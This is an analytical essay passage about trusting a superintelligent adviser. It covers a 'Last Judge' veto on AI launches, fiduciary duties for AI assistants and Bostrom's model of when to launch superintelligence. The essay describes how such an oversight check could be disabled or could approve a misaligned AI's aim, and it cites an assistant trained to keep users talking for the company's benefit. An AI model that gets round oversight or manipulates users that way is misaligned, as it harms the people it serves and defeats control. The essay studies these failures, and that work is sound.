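A LessWrong post, *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, argues that a judge doesn't make it less urgent to work out what an AI should aim at. It considers a version in which an extrapolated person holds the off switch. The switch might not work, or reckless people might remove it because they are sure their aim is correct. If the judge kept saying no while a rival team was about to launch something terrible, even sensible people might decide that the judge was faulty and risk disabling the switch.

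The judge could also work as built and still approve a disaster. In the post's main example, engineers try to extrapolate a man named Steve, but because they misunderstand what a human mind is, they produce a being that depends on the details of Steve's neurons but isn't a version of him. The being understands the whole situation, but it is too uncomfortable about not having come from a human to interfere with a human project, so it lets the launch go ahead. Steve doesn't object because he sees nothing wrong with the AI's aim, and the AI doesn't object because the mistaken definitions gave it that aim.

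The example is contrived, but Steve's own failure is realistic, because an unextrapolated human judge can easily approve a bad aim without seeing what is wrong with it. The post compares the judge to a seatbelt, which is useful to a sensible driver but dangerous to one who thinks it makes crashes harmless. Ana's veto has another limit. If the adviser is aiming at the wrong thing, rejecting every enhancement it designs won't make it design a good one.

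### A comprehensible reason for an incomprehensible result

Yudkowsky could imagine handing the world over to wishes that nobody now understands, but he wrote, "I would want there to be a comprehensible reason." These positions are compatible because a reason to trust a result can be much simpler than the reasons behind it. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, and people who can't follow them can still understand why a proof checker is reliable.

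One such reason would be evidence that the adviser's procedure works. Yudkowsky's general safety rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. Researchers could test the procedure on a thousand people choosing between jobs or cities, with half following its advice and half their own judgement. If the first half did much better by standards that both halves accepted, Ana would have a reason she could understand. That result would support following the adviser's career advice more strongly than it would support accepting the enhancement.

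The adviser could instead describe a chain of possible Anas, each a little better informed than the last. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to start from the person's current self and keep track of how far it had moved from there. Ana might not understand the fiftieth version, but she could understand the first few and see that the chain began with what she cares about. The LessWrong post describes Dave, who approves of an extrapolation procedure if and only if it produces Dave. If engineers require the final person to approve of the procedure, they will favour people like him. Each Ana should therefore approve the next one before the change, although her values could still drift.

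The third possibility is a record of warnings that turned out to be right. Suppose the adviser has warned people against ordinary plans, such as a house move or a business partnership, for reasons they couldn't follow. If its warnings meant nothing, 30% of those who went ahead would regret it, and if they were sound, 90% would. Ana starts out 10% confident that they are sound. If five people ignore a warning and all regret it, her confidence should rise to about 96%. Their regret is good evidence because they still have roughly the values they had before, unlike someone who praises an enhancement that changed what she wants. Researchers would have to make sure that the people who ignored warnings weren't just unusually reckless. But this record mostly supports heeding the adviser's warnings, and the offer is an instruction rather than a warning.

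Yudkowsky said that without a comprehensible reason, he found it hard to remember why he cared. Ana could be convinced by the adviser's good record that it is right and still not see how the enhanced life connects to anything she values. A chain that began with her love for her sister might show her the connection, but she would need other evidence that the adviser had described the chain honestly.

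### Advisers with a duty to the user

People often accept a surgeon's or lawyer's advice partly because these professionals have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interests first. Two papers from 2026 propose extending this duty to AI assistants.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the duty on the companies that develop and run the assistants. They control how an assistant behaves, and its users can't see the training data or check whose interests it serves. A company that designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for its user in effect undertakes to act for that user, so Lange concludes that it owes the user loyalty, care, good faith and candour. It could breach these duties without harming anyone, for instance by training its assistant to keep users talking for the company's benefit.

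Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, describes how an AI assistant might act as a user's fiduciary. If a user asked about small-business loans and payday lenders had funded the platform, the assistant would have to disclose this funding. It would gently challenge harmful impulses and admit uncertainty, even if this made users less satisfied in the short run. Erickson recognises that acting in someone's best interest can conflict with doing what they ask. His assistant would be an adviser rather than a moral authority, and could warn someone about vaping while still answering their questions about it.

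If the company behind Ana's adviser earned money from every enhancement, these duties would require it to deal with the conflict of interest or at least tell her about it. A court could enforce many of these duties without understanding velling, because judges can read contracts and ask what the company trained the adviser to do. Judges would find it much harder to decide whether the enhancement was in Ana's best interest, since they would need to choose a standard and might not understand the evidence. The law would also do little to restrain a superintelligence that had aims of its own and didn't care whether anyone sued its developer.

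### What each choice costs

Ana can compare her options without deciding whether the adviser is right. Suppose she has 40 years left and a year of her present life is worth 1. An enhanced year is worth 2 if the adviser is right and −2 if it is wrong. The best possible total is 80 if the adviser is right and 40 if it is wrong. The table shows how far each choice falls short of the best total in each case.

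| Choice | Loss if the adviser is right | Loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse for good | 40 | 0 |
| Accept now | 0 | 120 |
| Study for five years, then decide alone | 5 if she accepts, 40 if she refuses | 105 if she accepts, 0 if she refuses |
| Let volunteers go first, decide in five years | 5 | 0 |
| Try it for a year, then return and decide | 0 | 3 |

If her only choices are to accept now or refuse for good, she should accept when she is more than 75% sure the adviser is right. If she can wait for volunteers, she should accept now only when she is more than 96% sure.

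The last two rows look so good partly because they depend on the assumptions that volunteers' reports are honest and informative, that the trial is fully reversible, and that its first year resembles the later ones. A zero for Ana also leaves out the volunteers' losses, which total 1,200 if ten people like her accept and the adviser is wrong. An enhancement that made Ana content would leave her able to return but unwilling to, so the return should be automatic, and she should decide whether to resume the enhancement once her old values are restored.

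Refusing permanently may reflect a bias towards the status quo. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to check for this. If Ana doesn't want a better memory, she can ask whether she would want a worse one. If she rejects both, she needs some reason to think that her present memory is about the best amount. The LessWrong page *Reversal test* gives the example of asking people who oppose longer lives whether shorter ones would be better. It adds that people who prefer the status quo can often meet the challenge. Ana might say that she has built her friendships and habits around the memory she has, or that she can't undo the change. The test is also hard to apply to velling, because nobody knows what it would mean for her to have less of it than she has now.

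### The cost of delay

The table assumes that Ana has time to wait. If she had an illness that would kill her in two years, a five-year wait would be the same as refusing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to everyone now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or about 310 million over five years. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

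In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. A superintelligence that went well could keep their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* can be as high as 97%. The figure depends heavily on the size of the gain. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

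In Bostrom's fuller models, safety research reduces the risk over time, and distant or additional years count for less. In many cases, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He doesn't conclude that people should accept a 97% risk. If safety progress is very slow, it is better to launch sooner because waiting gains little, unless the initial risk is so high that it is better never to launch. When people can test the system, the best plan is to launch early if tests go well and wait longer if they don't. In his model, though, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe still passes each test 80% of the time.

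The best time to launch also differs between people. The old and the sick gain most from an early launch, while the young and healthy have more time to wait. A young Last Judge who vetoed a launch for ten years might live to benefit from the delay, but many older people would not.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and never mentions consent. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000, and thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic says Bostrom's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply is that it considers only the interests of existing people, which may be one component of a more plausible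 view. That seems a fair defence of the model, but it means nobody should treat its launch dates as recommendations.

People also disagree about whether a delay could be undone. Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong, including work moving to less scrupulous developers and a temporary pause becoming a permanent ban. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) sees little risk of a pause lasting extremely long, because people wouldn't forget about something so valuable. Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement. His *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

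These disputes are about whether to build a superintelligence, but in the offer one already exists. Most of the benefit in Bostrom's calculation comes from longer, healthier lives, which people already know they want. The adviser could cure heart disease without anyone taking up velling. So a society could accept cures quickly and still hold back from irreversible changes to people's minds. Few people would die because of that delay unless the cures required those changes. Ana would still lose some years of a better, perhaps vastly better, life by waiting. But Bostrom found that assuming life after superintelligence would be 1,000 or even 10,000 times better, rather than more modestly improved, makes little difference to the best launch date, because once the future looks good enough, living to reach it matters most.
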